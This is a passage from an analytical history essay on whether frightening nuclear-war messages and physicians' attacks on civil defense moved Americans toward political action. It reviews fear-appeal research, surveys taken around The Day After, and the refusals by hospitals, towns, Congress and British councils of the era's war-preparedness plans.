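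Personal and collective efficacy are hard to separate, though. Schatz cites a 1990 study by Kanofsky in which antinuclear behavior correlated at 0.31 with belief in individual efficacy and 0.29 with belief in collective efficacy. The two beliefs correlated with each other at 0.77, so people who thought the group could make a difference tended to think they could too, or else they treated the two kinds of question as much the same.

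### Frightening men and women

McClenney and Neiss (1989) came closest to testing the kinds of speech that activists were arguing about. Some people received a frightening communication about nuclear arms, some received one meant to raise their sense of efficacy, and others received plain information. They measured how much people remembered, what they intended to do, and whether they took political action on arms control. The experiment is also the second of three studies in a University of Connecticut dissertation, *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*.

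Men who received the frightening version were less likely to act than men who received either of the other versions, while women who received it were more likely to act.

If this is right, fear could easily appear to have no effect in a study that doesn't separate men from women. Suppose 20 percent of men and women act after hearing plain information, and a frightening speech raises this to 30 percent among women and lowers it to 10 percent among men. In an audience with equal numbers of each, 20 percent would still act. The speech would increase action in a group like Caldicott's Women's Party for Survival and reduce it in a mostly male audience, such as soldiers.

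McClenney and Neiss attributed the difference to how men learn to respond to fear, which they called the "macho" response. This is plausible, but they did not examine how the men had grown up. They also found that people who showed less denial were more likely to act, as Witte's model would later predict. In their statistical model, denial and a sense of power over political events both affected people's intentions, which in turn affected behavior. These results do not show that encouragement worked better than plain information.

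### What changed after *The Day After*

ABC broadcast *The Day After* on November 20, 1983. Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, estimates that about 100 million people watched and that 62 percent of the television sets in use were tuned to it. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, put the audience at over 80 million. They were among the quickest researchers to respond, conducting random national telephone surveys that evening, before and after the broadcast.

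The film dramatized much of what PSR's speakers had been describing, and viewers came away believing more of it. According to Fiske's review of dozens of studies, people were more pessimistic after the broadcast about whether there would be shelters, adequate medical care and enough food. They expected more social chaos and fewer survivors, rated their own chances lower, and were more doubtful that the country could rebuild. But the film did not discuss policy or whether political action works, so it came close to presenting the physicians' case against civil defense without their remedy.

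People also thought about nuclear war more, although this faded after several weeks. The increase occurred among both viewers and non-viewers, so Fiske attributes it more to the publicity than to the film. One experiment suggested that the film upset people more because they had been warned it would be upsetting.

Policy preferences did not change in any of the 14 reports Fiske cites, which used everything from classroom to national samples and intervals from minutes to months. Support for a nuclear freeze had little room to grow, since 77 percent of Americans already favored one if both sides took part. Viewers did not flood the White House, Congress or the newspapers with letters, but some called a toll-free antinuclear number or contacted PSR and similar groups, mostly to ask for information. A 1970 study of an earlier film, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, had similarly found that the film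 made people more anxious and less keen to survive a nuclear war but did not change their views on policy.

The evidence on political efficacy is less settled. Fiske concluded in 1986 that the film had essentially no effect on it, but Schofield and Pavelchak reported a decline in *Fallout From The Day After* (1989). For their household survey, they questioned the same people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Respondents now gave themselves a lower chance of surviving and had less desire to survive. They also believed less strongly that their own political actions could help prevent a nuclear war, and their feelings about such a war had become more passive. Schofield and Pavelchak called the reactions "depressive in nature". Yet people were more likely than before to say they intended to act against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film.

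This result deserves more weight than one study against many usually would, because questioning the same people twice picks up small changes that comparing two separate samples can miss. Participants' faith in survival and their faith in politics fell together, which counts against the idea that people gain faith in politics when they lose faith in survival.

The rise in intentions is harder to explain. Steyaert (1985), in a study of 63 undergraduates, hypothesized that viewers would intend to do less, because the film would frighten them without showing them a clear way to remove the threat. In Schofield and Pavelchak's survey, viewers' beliefs changed as this reasoning suggests, but they intended to do more.

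Self-interest does not explain it well. Suppose a viewer's estimate of her chance of surviving a war fell from 20 to 10 percent. Her estimated chance of dying would rise from 80 to 90 percent, which would make preventing the war 1.125 times as valuable to her. If her estimate of her own influence also fell, by more than about 11 percent, political action would be worth less to her than before. A simpler explanation is that she had spent a week hearing about nuclear war, and people are more likely to act on opinions they already hold while an issue is on their minds. If so, intentions would have faded along with the publicity.

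The survey also had no comparison group that the controversy had not reached, and the film was not the only nuclear news. That fall, scientists announced the theory of nuclear winter, which held that smoke from burning cities would darken and chill the earth. Powell's master's thesis on the anxieties of the period examines the film together with the publicity for this theory. That November, new American missiles were also arriving in Europe, and the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in Geneva.

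Comparing viewers with nonviewers does not solve the problem, because people chose whether to watch. In the Connecticut dissertation's first study, seeing *The Day After* had no effect on attitudes or behavior, but people who felt more control over political events were more likely to see it. A researcher who questioned people only after the broadcast could have found that viewers felt more control than nonviewers and wrongly credited the film.

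Some people think the film mattered far more than these studies suggest. GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023) features the producer and professor David Craig, whose book argues that the film helped end the Cold War. It could have done so by influencing a few officials without changing public opinion, so surveys of the public can neither support nor refute his argument.

### Whether frightening speeches made people numb

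By the mid-1980s some of the movement's supporters thought it was frightening people too much. Insiders called speeches like Caldicott's "bombing runs". Sanford Gottlieb, of United Campuses to Prevent Nuclear War, warned in 1985 that courses heavy on blast, fire and radiation left many students feeling "more impotent and depressed than before the class began."

Sandman and Valenti turned this worry into a general argument in their 1986 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They thought frightening speeches energized committed activists and made apathetic people pay attention, but drove people who were already terrified or numb deeper into numbness. Since they believed that most of the public was numb by then, they expected the speeches to do more harm than good. Activists' confidence in the speeches was weak evidence that they worked, because the activists had not been numb to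 begin with. Sandman and Valenti recommended appealing to anger, love and hope instead, and offering people a first step that was easy, public and likely to feel effective.

Sandman and Valenti acknowledged the evidence against their view. Its classic support was a 1953 experiment in which ninth graders responded better to a mild talk about brushing their teeth than to an alarming one about dangers such as oral cancer. Most later research did not support this finding. Two reviews in the 1980s concluded that the stronger the fear appeal, the more people's attitudes and behavior changed. In one study Sandman and Valenti cite, researchers trying to win support for community fallout shelters in the early 1960s found that strong threats to people's families worked better than threats to the individual.

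Sandman and Valenti answered that nearly all of this research dealt with people who weren't very frightened. A film about home fires may persuade someone to buy a smoke alarm, they argued, but it is useless to a person whose house is already burning. They could cite some studies in which mild messages worked as well as strong ones, or better, with anxious audiences. But for ethical reasons, hardly anyone had tried strong fear appeals on people who were already terrified, so they called their claim about numb audiences a "wager".

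Sandman and Valenti cited a figure that counts against the wager. In one of the two reviews, the correlation between how frightening a message was and how frightened the audience became was only 0.36, which they used to show that the experiments had not produced much fear. But if messages designed to frighten people usually frighten them only a little, most of PSR's listeners were probably not terrified into numbness either.

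The listener in Jane Wales's story, who interrupted a "bombing run" talk to ask what people could do, does not sound numb. Someone who had shut out all feeling about nuclear war would be unlikely to attend, let alone demand instructions. The listener lacked a remedy, and the speaker could have offered one without making the bomb less frightening. The passive feelings and lost efficacy that Schofield and Pavelchak found are better evidence for the critics, although intentions to act also rose.

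### The average effect of a frightening message

Bigsby and Albarracín's *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (2022) combined 158 comparisons from 84 manuscripts, with 19,736 participants in all. Each comparison set a fear appeal against a weaker one, a non-frightening message or no message. The outcome was people's intentions, their behavior, or both.

On average, the fear appeals moved people toward the recommended action by 0.31 of a standard deviation. An effect of that size means that about 62 percent of people who received a fear appeal would score above the average of those who did not. The effect depended on what the message told people about the action.

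| What the frightening message told people | Comparisons | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| The action works | 81 | 0.35 |
| Nothing about whether it works | 60 | 0.18 |
| The action may not work | 17 | 0.23 |
| You are able to do it | 44 | 0.29 |
| Nothing about whether you are able | 104 | 0.31 |
| The action is difficult | 10 | 0.09 |

Only information that the action works clearly strengthened a fear appeal. The difference was larger in experiments that deliberately varied efficacy information within a frightening message. In those experiments, people who learned that the action worked, with or without reassurance that they could do it, scored about 0.8 of a standard deviation higher than people who received discouraging information or none. Someone planning an antinuclear speech could conclude that it should include evidence that political action works.

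The messages in the third row are the closest to the physicians' attack on shelters. In one study, researchers frightened people about HIV and told them they could become infected even while using a condom. Under Witte's model, such a message should backfire. These messages did not backfire on average, but there were only 17 of them, and the estimate is too imprecise to show whether discouraging people works better or worse than saying nothing. Bigsby and Albarracín think researchers have run few such studies because many consider it unethical to weaken people's confidence in a protective action.

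The evidence on self-efficacy is also weak, because only one of the 84 manuscripts varied it separately from response efficacy. The small differences in the lower half of the table therefore do not prove that people's confidence in their own ability to act is unimportant.

Applying the average to nuclear war is also risky. Four-fifths of the messages concerned health dangers, which listeners can usually do something about. The closest category, which Bigsby and Albarracín describe as environmental or social concerns, had only 11 comparisons and an average effect of 0.06, about a fifth of the overall figure. The effect may be smaller because one person can do so little about such problems, although the studies also differed in other ways.

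The samples were also 74 percent female on average. If McClenney and Neiss were right about men, an average drawn mainly from women overstates how useful fear is with a mixed audience. A 2008 study by Nabi, Roskos-Ewoldsen and Carpentier, which Bigsby and Albarracín discuss, hints at the same pattern. Men who thought they knew a lot about the subject responded better to a message about efficacy alone than to a fear appeal, while women who thought they knew a lot responded about equally to both.

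Researchers also have not fully ruled out the old idea that people can be too frightened to act. Studies that compared different groups of people found that persuasion rose steadily with fear. Recent studies that followed the same people through different levels of fear found a curve instead of a straight line, so Sandman and Valenti may still be right about some listeners.

### The experiment that is missing

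The physicians made two claims, that shelters would fail and that political action might work. Testing the effect of the first claim would require an experiment that lowered people's protective efficacy, held their political efficacy constant, and measured whether they became more or less active. No such experiment has come to light. Fiske's review does not describe one, and Bigsby and Albarracín found no study that combined encouraging with discouraging efficacy information, as the physicians did. Kause and colleagues' map of 256 articles does not describe one either, but it sorts the articles by theme, theory, sample and measure, so a relevant experiment could still be among them.

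*The Day After* was a partial substitute. It lowered people's estimates of their chances of survival, but it also made nuclear war more salient and, according to Schofield and Pavelchak, lowered people's sense of political efficacy. McClenney and Neiss tried to raise efficacy rather than lower confidence in protection.

Some newer research combines beliefs that such an experiment would have to separate. Lytle and Karl (2020), in *Understanding Americans' Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior*, surveyed 2,050 Americans in the spring of 2018 and 1,479 that summer. They asked how likely people were to contact an official about nuclear threats and to put together an emergency kit, and predicted that apathetic people would do less. But their apathy score averages answers about whether people avoid nuclear news, prefer to ignore the possibility of an attack, and think there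 is little they could do to save their own lives. The last is low protective efficacy. An activist who read everything about nuclear war and expected to die in one would score 1, 1 and 5 on the three five-point scales, and the average of 2.3 would make them look mildly apathetic. The three answers were positively correlated in both surveys, which is some evidence that people who expect to die also avoid the subject.

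Morris (1986), in *Nuclear Issues and Student Sense of Control*, evaluated a peace education course in Burnaby, British Columbia, where many young people felt helpless to prevent or survive a nuclear war. After the course, 199 elementary pupils, mostly seventh graders, believed more strongly that they could help prevent war. A similar course did not change this belief among 52 university students.

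A proper test would need at least three groups, all of whom read the same account of the danger and the same evidence that citizens can influence arms policy. One group would also read that a shelter could save them, a second would read that it could not, and a third would read nothing about shelters. The researchers would not have to lie, because each claim is true of some attacks. The first group could read about fallout far from the explosion, and the second about blast and fire in a city, provided that the researchers explained the difference afterwards. They would also have to check that political efficacy was the same in all the groups, since the message about shelters might change it.

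Telling people that a shelter will fail also tells them that they are more likely to die, which would still complicate the results. The third group, who had never heard of the shelter, helps with this. If they were as active as people who had just learned that it was useless, losing the hope of protection would not have made people more active.

Experiments should measure something people do, such as signing a petition or writing to a member of Congress. Lytle and Karl recorded whether people clicked on links to more information, and between a fifth and a quarter did. Kause and colleagues call for preregistered experiments that measure behavior, having found only four preregistered studies, in which researchers commit to a plan before seeing the data. Such an experiment would need to be much larger than Fox and Schofield's. If 30 percent of one group signed a petition and 40 percent of another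 did, a researcher would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

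## How hospitals, towns and Congress turned down the plans

Unlike the people in those experiments, who decided alone whether to act, hospital boards and city councils had to decide together and in public. In the early 1980s the Defense Department asked civilian hospitals to promise beds for a future war, and planners paid by FEMA drew up evacuation plans for towns. A board or council that thought such plans useless or dangerous could refuse, and a few determined members might be enough to persuade it to. People who had lost faith in shelters could therefore take political action locally, with a better chance of success than if they wrote to the president.

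### Fifty thousand beds

The hospital dispute was over a plan officially unrelated to nuclear war. In 1978 the armed forces had fewer than 20,000 hospital beds equipped and staffed, and Pentagon planners expected the next large war overseas to be too short and intense to leave time to add more. GAO's *The Congress Should Mandate Formation Of A Military-VA-Civilian Contingency Hospital System* (1980) reports that in March 1979 a contractor, Maximus, proposed that civilian hospitals in 41 metropolitan areas agree in advance to lend about 40,000 beds. The Defense Department adopted the idea as the Civilian-Military Contingency Hospital System and later set the goal at 50,000 beds.

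GAO advised the department in October 1979 to suspend the plan. Nobody had established that the civilian beds and staff would be available, and planners had only begun to consider the Veterans Administration, which had more than 85,000 beds. The department went ahead, saying it would settle these questions as it proceeded. A hospital could have rejected the plan for GAO's reasons alone, without mentioning nuclear war.

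Coleman, a Catholic moral theologian, examined the plan in *The Hospital Response* (1982). Each participating hospital signed a memorandum promising 50 to 80 beds if the president declared a national emergency. The government would pay the hospital's regular charges, and the hospital would take part in a yearly exercise. According to the program's handbook, a future large war overseas would probably end quickly and produce casualties "at a higher rate than any other war in history." Opponents thought only nuclear weapons could do that.

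In March 1982 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published statements by PSR's executive committee and by John Beary, a Pentagon health official, both of which Synapse summarized. PSR quoted advisers to the administration who expected the United States to use battlefield nuclear weapons first if it was losing a conventional war to the Soviet Union, and strategic ones if those failed. PSR argued that a hospital reserving beds for a big war in Europe was therefore reserving them for a nuclear war, and that by signing up it would help the public believe such a war was survivable. Beary denied that the plan was for a limited nuclear war. He wrote that conventional weapons could also cause the "blast and thermal injuries" mentioned in the plan's literature, but that it would be "absurd to deny the possibility" of nuclear use while nuclear weapons existed.

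Other Pentagon officials differed in emphasis. John Moxley, the assistant secretary for health affairs, wrote in May 1981 that a conventional war could escalate to "a tactical nuclear exchange" and that planners had to consider this. In January 1982 the program's deputy director, Michael Vojtasko, wrote that the system did not assume the treatment of nuclear casualties. The statements can both be true, because planners may consider a possibility without reserving beds for it, but a suspicious doctor had some reason to give Moxley's more weight.

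PSR also cited the number of beds as evidence of a nuclear plan. By its count, the military already had access to 112,000 beds, and another 50,000 would bring the total to 162,000, more than the 153,000 casualties of 15 years in Vietnam. This evidence is weak. The Pentagon was preparing for a much larger and faster war than Vietnam, and AUSA pointed out that American military hospitals had about 300,000 beds at the end of the Second World War, when nearly all their patients had come from conventional fighting.

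The physicians' medical evidence did not fit this case well either. The no-medical-response message depended on hospitals being destroyed and doctors killed. If nuclear weapons exploded only in Europe, American hospitals would be intact, and a wounded soldier flown to Boston could be treated there. PSR therefore had to add either that the war would spread to American cities, which was plausible, or that reserving beds would make leaders more willing to risk such a war, which could not be shown with medical figures.

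### The hospitals that refused

Several of the early refusals came from Catholic hospitals in California. In October 1981 Archbishop John Quinn of San Francisco urged Catholic hospitals to oppose the system if it rested on "the illusion" of an effective medical response to nuclear war. That month the administrator of Queen of the Valley Hospital in Napa withdrew its agreement to take part, citing the growing acceptance of nuclear war as a rational possibility. Mary's Help Hospital in Daly City also withdrew, because it did not want to deceive the public about what medicine could do. In December the Sisters of Mercy in Burlingame told the hospitals they sponsored not to sign, because they believed a conventional war would inevitably turn nuclear. The University of California also kept its five major hospitals out, but its officials cited state privacy law and their existing emergency programs.

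In November, Cambridge City Hospital in Massachusetts refused to join the war injury plan. One member of its planning board said that joining "could be interpreted as pro-nuclear" (Baughman, 1981, *Hospital Rejects War Injury Plan*). Another said that the hospital's small size and a wish not to seem unpatriotic had also influenced the board, though that wish would seem a reason to join. City Councilor David Wylie wanted refusal to put pressure on Washington. Until the country was ready for serious arms reductions, he said, "no one should be cooperating with the federal government."

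Two other Harvard-affiliated hospitals, Beth Israel and New England Deaconess, declined to join directly but unofficially promised 105 and 25 beds for a national emergency. Their combined total was more than twice the 50 beds with which Brigham and Women's joined.

By October 1983, Beth Israel and Deaconess were clearing beds for bandaged soldiers in a drill, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Hospitals Admit 'Wounded' In Defense Department Drill* (1983). More than 780 hospitals took part nationwide, including 37 in the Boston area. Ten Boston-area hospitals declined because they could not empty enough beds in a war. Four more declined because of staff dissension, which Captain DeCesare, an Army planner, attributed to politics. Saint Elizabeth's took six months to accept while its staff debated whether joining would make nuclear war more feasible. DeCesare told the newspaper that the system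 was "strictly for a conventional war" and agreed with PSR that the casualties of a nuclear war would far outnumber the available beds.

The plan grew despite the refusals. Beary had counted 433 hospitals and nearly 36,000 beds by early 1982. When the department ended the system on January 1, 1986, it had 63,323 beds, well over its goal, according to *A Study to Develop a Conceptual Outline of an Integrated CONUS Medical Mobilization Plan* (Lorenzen, 1988). The National Disaster Medical System carried on the idea and extended it to peacetime disasters. By July 1988 about 1,600 hospitals had promised it more than 112,000 beds. The Pentagon had said its original plan was for the kind of war later fought in the Gulf. In January 1991 the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that about half of Los Angeles County's general hospitals were ready to take patients from veterans' hospitals, freeing beds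 there for Gulf War casualties.

The hospitals that refused had little chance of blocking the plan. The Pentagon needed less than 4% of the country's roughly 1.4 million hospital beds, so it could ask another hospital if one refused. *Medical profession and nuclear war* describes most physicians as neutral and those who resisted federal policy as a minority.

### Whether refusing endangered soldiers

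Beary wrote to The New York Times in November 1981 that the protesters were jeopardizing the care of wounded soldiers. AUSA accused PSR's doctors of holding soldiers' lives hostage. The military did have a shortage of wartime medical care. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Will America Be Able to Treat Its Battlefield Wounded?*, Beary estimated in 1981 that only one in ten wounded soldiers would receive lifesaving care in a conventional NATO war.

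But Pentagon officials attributed much of that shortage to a lack of hospitals, equipment and surgeons that they could send overseas. A hospital bed in Cambridge would help only soldiers who survived long enough to be flown home. Other hospitals supplied more than enough beds, so the refusals probably endangered nobody. If every hospital had followed PSR's advice, the charge would have been much harder to answer.

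The American Medical Association and the American Hospital Association both endorsed the plan. The hospital association's president, J. Alexander McMahon, could not understand how anyone thought that refusing would deter nuclear war. One hospital's refusal would not, but Mary's Help had said it was refusing so as not to mislead the public. Brigadier General William Winkler, who commanded an Army hospital in San Francisco, replied to Mary's Help that soldiers, like firemen, had to prepare before the fire started. His comparison holds only if preparing for war does not make it more likely, and PSR argued that reserving beds did.

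### Cambridge writes its own pamphlet

Wylie had already helped Cambridge reject its evacuation plan earlier in 1981. The state wanted residents to drive more than 100 miles west to Greenfield and stay in schools and other public buildings. The Harvard Crimson's *Councilors Debate Nuclear 'Threat'* reports an almost three-hour hearing on the plan. Caldicott testified, as did George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had helped build the first atomic bombs. Kistiakowsky said that people fleeing along Route 2 would only die more slowly. Councilor Saundra Graham doubted that they would even reach Route 2, given the usual rush-hour traffic. Daniel Forbes, a state civil defense official, defended the plan as a deterrent and said that with a good plan "the chances are we'll never have to use it."

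The following week the council told the city's civil defense director to stop planning the evacuation and to campaign for disarmament instead, according to McKibben's *Cambridge To Advocate Disarmament*. It also ordered a pamphlet explaining why nothing short of nuclear disarmament could protect the city. Cambridge circulated about 30,000 copies that summer and then printed 10,000 more, at a total cost of less than $6,000, according to The Harvard Crimson's *City Reprints Civil Defense Brochure*.

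Council members reasoned that people would be more likely to favor disarmament if they understood the effects of a nuclear war and their own chances of surviving one. Cambridge had in effect adopted the physicians' theory of persuasion as policy. The Christian Science Monitor's *In short (3)* (1981) reports that the booklet also advised readers to inform themselves and then tell their leaders what they had concluded.

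Officials in Baltimore, Sacramento and Madison expressed interest in using the pamphlet as a model. By late October at least four other towns were considering similar ones, and Cambridge residents wanted to host a conference of cities to plan joint activities, according to The Harvard Crimson's *City's Disarmament Pamphlet Lauded* (1981).

Interest from other councils does not show that the pamphlet changed residents' minds, and no survey of its readers is known. *Creating Nuclear Free Communities* (Skinner, 1984) reports that in November 1983 Cambridge voters defeated a measure that would have banned work and research on nuclear weapons in the city. The vote is a poor test of the council's theory, because backing a research ban required more of voters in a university city than agreeing with a pamphlet did. Cambridge was also an easy place to organize such a protest, because PSR's president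 lived nearby and the council was proud of having its own foreign policy.

### A civil defense official who said no

In Greensboro, North Carolina, the objections came from the person in charge of civil defense. Marilyn Braun had taken the job of running emergency management for the city and surrounding Guilford County mainly to work on energy emergencies. In Southern Exposure's *Duck and Cover*, published in late 1982, she describes going through the office's files with her assistant and finding no plan that would protect anyone. The office was paying $1,200 a year to store outdated medical supplies and food unfit to eat. The relocation plan would send 360,000 people into six neighboring counties. One of those counties had three doctors, one of whom was moving away.

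Braun had no moral objection to protecting people from nuclear attack, and she said she had spent four years looking for a way to do it. But she asked why the president didn't just carry a shovel if protection against fallout was so simple. She told a House subcommittee in April 1982 that she had come to question FEMA's objectivity, and she began removing local buildings from the national list of fallout shelters.

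Her account of her audiences offers some evidence on whether such news makes people turn away. At first they laughed or did not want to hear about nuclear war. In 1982 groups began asking for that talk instead of the ones on tornadoes and blackouts, and all but two of the letters she received were supportive. People who invite a speaker or write a letter are not a random sample, and by 1982 nuclear war was in the news everywhere, but church groups and the Gibsonville Ladies Club were asking to hear an official tell them that they had no protection.

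Alexandria, Virginia, unanimously rejected a plan to send 19,000 of its residents across the mountains to Webster Springs, West Virginia, a town with fewer than 1,000 people and two grocery stores. The mayor of Webster Springs had not heard about the plan and asked a reporter to confirm the number.

Morrissey's *A Blast from the Past* includes an account of how residents of Burlington, Connecticut, protested their evacuation plan by following it. The Burlington Organization for the Movement of Bodies to Safety, or BOMBS, led them on a mock evacuation to Becket, Massachusetts. They took portable toilets and boxes of diapers, and they sent a cablegram to Moscow explaining that the exercise was not the prelude to an attack. Both towns were conservative and Republican, and only one car carried activists from the local freeze organization. The humor let people take part who might never have gone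 to a disarmament meeting.

### Thirty-nine refusals

By June 1982, according to GAO, 39 local governments had rejected key parts of the civil defense program, mostly relocation. They were only about one in 80 of the 3,135 jurisdictions for which FEMA wanted plans, but they included New York, Houston, San Francisco and Seattle. Those four cities had nearly 10 million inhabitants, about 7 percent of all the people FEMA intended to move.

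In two of the four FEMA regions that GAO visited, state planners were writing plans despite local opposition. They could write a plan without a local council's help, but local officials would have had to carry it out.

Most local governments cooperated at least enough to give planners information, but then neglected the finished plans because their officials were more interested in natural disasters and industrial accidents. This neglect probably hurt relocation more than the open refusals did. The big cities were furthest behind, partly because the states preferred to start with smaller, easier places. Only five of the 30 most populous risk areas, which together had about 84 million people, had completed even an initial plan.

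The 39 refusals are better evidence of opposition than these governments' inaction, because councils had to debate the refusals and vote on them. A county official who never updated the relocation plan may have thought it hopeless, or may have been busy preparing for a flood, so not all the inactive governments can be counted as having accepted PSR's view.

### What Congress paid for

Congress appropriated much less than FEMA requested for the first two years of the seven-year plan. GAO gives separate figures for nuclear attack preparedness, which included relocation planning and shelters.

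| | Requested (millions) | Appropriated (millions) | Share of request |
|---|---|---|---|
| All civil defense, 1983 | $252.3 | $147.9 | 59% |
| All civil defense, 1984 | $253.5 | $169.0 | 67% |
| Nuclear attack preparedness, 1983 | $46.2 | $19.2 | 42% |
| Nuclear attack preparedness, 1984 | $38.3 | $20.5 | 54% |

The nuclear part of the program did worse than the rest. In 1983 Congress gave FEMA $8.7 million of the $14.3 million it wanted for relocation planning and nothing for shelter supplies, so FEMA could keep writing plans but couldn't buy much of what they required.

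Even so, Congress was less hostile to civil defense than the table suggests. FEMA's 1983 request for nuclear attack preparedness was about four times the previous year's funding, and the $19.2 million it received was still roughly two-thirds more than the year before. The Heritage Foundation's *Is Ronald Reagan Abandoning Civil Defense?* (1985) puts the growth in total civil defense spending since 1982 at about 6 percent a year after inflation. In May 1984 the House voted 301 to 87 against eliminating the money for defense against nuclear attack. Congress refused to pay for a rapid expansion, but it had not accepted PSR's argument that civil defense was useless.

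The cuts are also weak evidence that the physicians or the councils had persuaded lawmakers, because civil defense had been short of money for most of its history, including years when hardly anyone was protesting. The Heritage Foundation thought the program suffered because it benefited everyone and so had no loud constituency that made it a top priority. Its opponents were louder, and Braun and PSR's speakers could at least give members of Congress reasons to keep funding low, as Congress usually did anyway.

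During fiscal year 1984, FEMA introduced the Integrated Emergency Management System, an early form of what planners now call an all-hazards approach, which uses the same plans and organizations for floods, industrial accidents and attacks. FEMA told GAO that the system would not replace the seven-year plan. But it suited local officials, who could improve their emergency centers without taking a position on nuclear war.

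The relocation program survived the physicians' campaign and several years of ridicule, and its budget was still growing when Reagan's own budget office proposed the cut that ended it. Early in 1985 the office proposed $119 million for civil defense, down from $181 million and far below the $285 million that FEMA had sought. The Heritage Foundation concluded that this apparently meant the effective end of crisis relocation. It found the decision baffling because Reagan had just asked Congress to support a missile defense, and shelters would have protected people from any warheads that got through.

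### Britain's canceled exercise

British civil defense met more effective resistance. The government's booklet *Protect and Survive* told families to stay at home and build a refuge indoors, so councils had nothing like the drive to Greenfield to mock. The public condemned the booklet anyway. Subterranea Britannica's *Civil Defence in the 1980s* calls the condemnation largely uninformed, but also describes how a growing number of local authorities declared themselves nuclear-free zones.

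These councils got their opportunity with Hard Rock, a national exercise planned for autumn 1982 and intended to be the biggest since the 1960s. Two county councils had declined to take part by July 1981 and four by October, according to Hansard (1981), the official record of Parliament. Hansard's *Operation Hard Rock*, from July 1982, lists 19 that had declined, out of 53 county councils in England and Wales. The 19 included all six of England's metropolitan counties, which contained Birmingham, Manchester, Liverpool, Leeds, Sheffield and Newcastle.

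On July 14 the home secretary, William Whitelaw, postponed the exercise. He told Parliament only that he was "not satisfied" with the state of local planning (Hansard, 1982). Newspaper reports summarized in Statewatch's *"Hard Rock" civil defence exercise cancelled* (1991) attributed the decision to the councils' boycott, which the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament supported.

Hard Rock was easier to block than the American hospital plan because it needed the whole country to take part in the same week. The Pentagon could replace a hospital that refused, but the Home Office had no substitute for a city such as Manchester. Councils that boycotted the exercise had not necessarily given up civil defense altogether, since they could still make plans. Whitelaw was also considering changes to the planning regulations under the Civil Defence Act of 1948, so the government might still have been able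 to compel the councils to do more.

British doctors' best-known contribution, the British Medical Association's *The Medical Effects of Nuclear War*, appeared the next year, in 1983. It concluded that the National Health Service could not cope with the casualties from even a single one-megaton bomb. The report came too late to have caused the boycott, but it gave the medical argument the backing of the country's main doctors' organization. PSR never had the American Medical Association's support in the hospital dispute.

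## Whether losing hope of protection led people to collective demands

Cambridge's council gave up on evacuation and took up disarmament in the same week. If losing hope of protection also pushed many Americans toward politics, they should first have lowered their estimates of their own chances of survival. Demand for preventing a war should then have risen, most of all among people who had heard the physicians' message.

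### When people stopped expecting to survive

In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who rated their chances in a nuclear war as poor rose from about 40 percent in the 1950s to about 70 percent in 1983. Fiske calls this the only major change in what people believed about nuclear war over those decades. In the early 1950s, 68 percent thought the military would protect the country completely or at least prevent heavy damage. Fiske suggests people lost this confidence because they came to see the Soviet Union as ahead in the arms race and no longer believed that a nuclear war could stay limited.

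Much of the loss of hope seems to have come before the physicians' campaign. The sociologist Jiri Nehnevajsa surveyed opinion on civil defense for the federal government over many years. His *Some Ecological Contexts of Attitudes Concerning Issues of Civil Defense* (1983) reports interviews with 1,620 people in the last weeks of 1978. Only 12.5 percent thought that "people around here" would have a good chance of surviving a war that started the next week, and 55 percent thought the chances were bad. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) compiles later polls from the 1980s.

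| Date | Whose survival, and in what war | Chances poor or bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | The respondent's own, nuclear war | about 40% |
| Late 1978 | "People around here," war next week | 55% |
| March 1982 | The respondent's own, limited attack on military bases | 51% |
| 1983 | The respondent's own, nuclear war | about 70% |

The questions differ too much for the four figures to be treated as a trend. But if the figures are roughly comparable, about half of the 30-point rise had happened by the end of 1978, more than a year before PSR's Harvard symposium.

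In the Pittsburgh surveys, Nehnevajsa scored answers from 0 for "very bad" chances to 100 for "very good," and the 1978 average was 31.5. *Some Issues in Emergency Management* (Nehnevajsa, 1987) reports an average of 27.4 for a similar question put to 1,595 adults in May and June 1987. Each step on the five-step scale is worth 25 points, so the drop is equivalent to about one person in six moving down one step. PSR's revival, the freeze campaign and *The Day After* all fell between the two surveys. Interviewers did the first in person and the second by telephone, which could have hidden a larger drop or created a small one. Either way, the physicians were speaking to people who were already pessimistic.

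### Pessimism without more demand

*Public mood*, a 1984 article in *Foreign Affairs*, came close to stating the causal claim. It argued that Americans had come to think they could neither win nor survive a nuclear war, and that this belief and their less black-and-white view of the Soviet Union suggested they were ready for more far-reaching arms control.

Seventy-seven percent of the public supported a freeze if both sides took part, but Fiske reports that support of this kind had held firm since 1945. Pollsters weren't asking about a freeze in 1945, so they must have asked about something similar, which makes the comparison loose. Still, pessimism about survival rose by 30 points without a matching rise in support for an agreement.

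Support may have been too high to rise much further. Urgency had more room to grow, but it fell. In 1959, when fewer people expected to die in a war, 64 percent of Americans named war as the nation's most urgent problem. In a December 1983 poll that Powell cites, only 18 percent put nuclear war first, and 52 percent named jobs or the economy. The deep recession in between would have pushed any other worry down the list, but the difference is still large.

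The fall of 1983 was an unusually good test of the theory. On October 30, the newspaper supplement *Parade* published an article on nuclear winter in which Carl Sagan told readers that neither a home shelter nor a flight to New Zealand would save them. In a box headed "Something you can do," *Parade* asked them to write to President Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and promised to deliver the letters. This was an especially clear version of the physicians' message, ruling out protection and proposing political action instead. *The Day After* aired three weeks later. Yet the share of Americans who said they worried "a lot" about nuclear war barely changed, from 59 percent in late September to 60 percent in early December. It had risen from 51 percent in June, but that rise coincided with an event unrelated to shelters, the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner.

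Powell suggests that the public may already have been saturated with worry by then. That is possible, but people can also worry without acting politically. In March 1982, 53 percent of Americans said they would not want to survive an all-out nuclear war, and by November 1985, 63 percent did. The freeze campaign was near its height during the first poll and well past it by the second, so hopelessness grew while the movement shrank.

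Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman's study of high school seniors, summarized by Powell, found a similar pattern. They analyzed surveys from 1975 to 1984 and separated "concern," meaning frequent worry about nuclear war, from "despair," the belief that annihilation was likely and that humanity would probably not survive. The two did not go together. Concerned students were more interested in government and more inclined to take part in politics, while despairing students were less interested, less inclined to take part, and felt more alienated from their communities.

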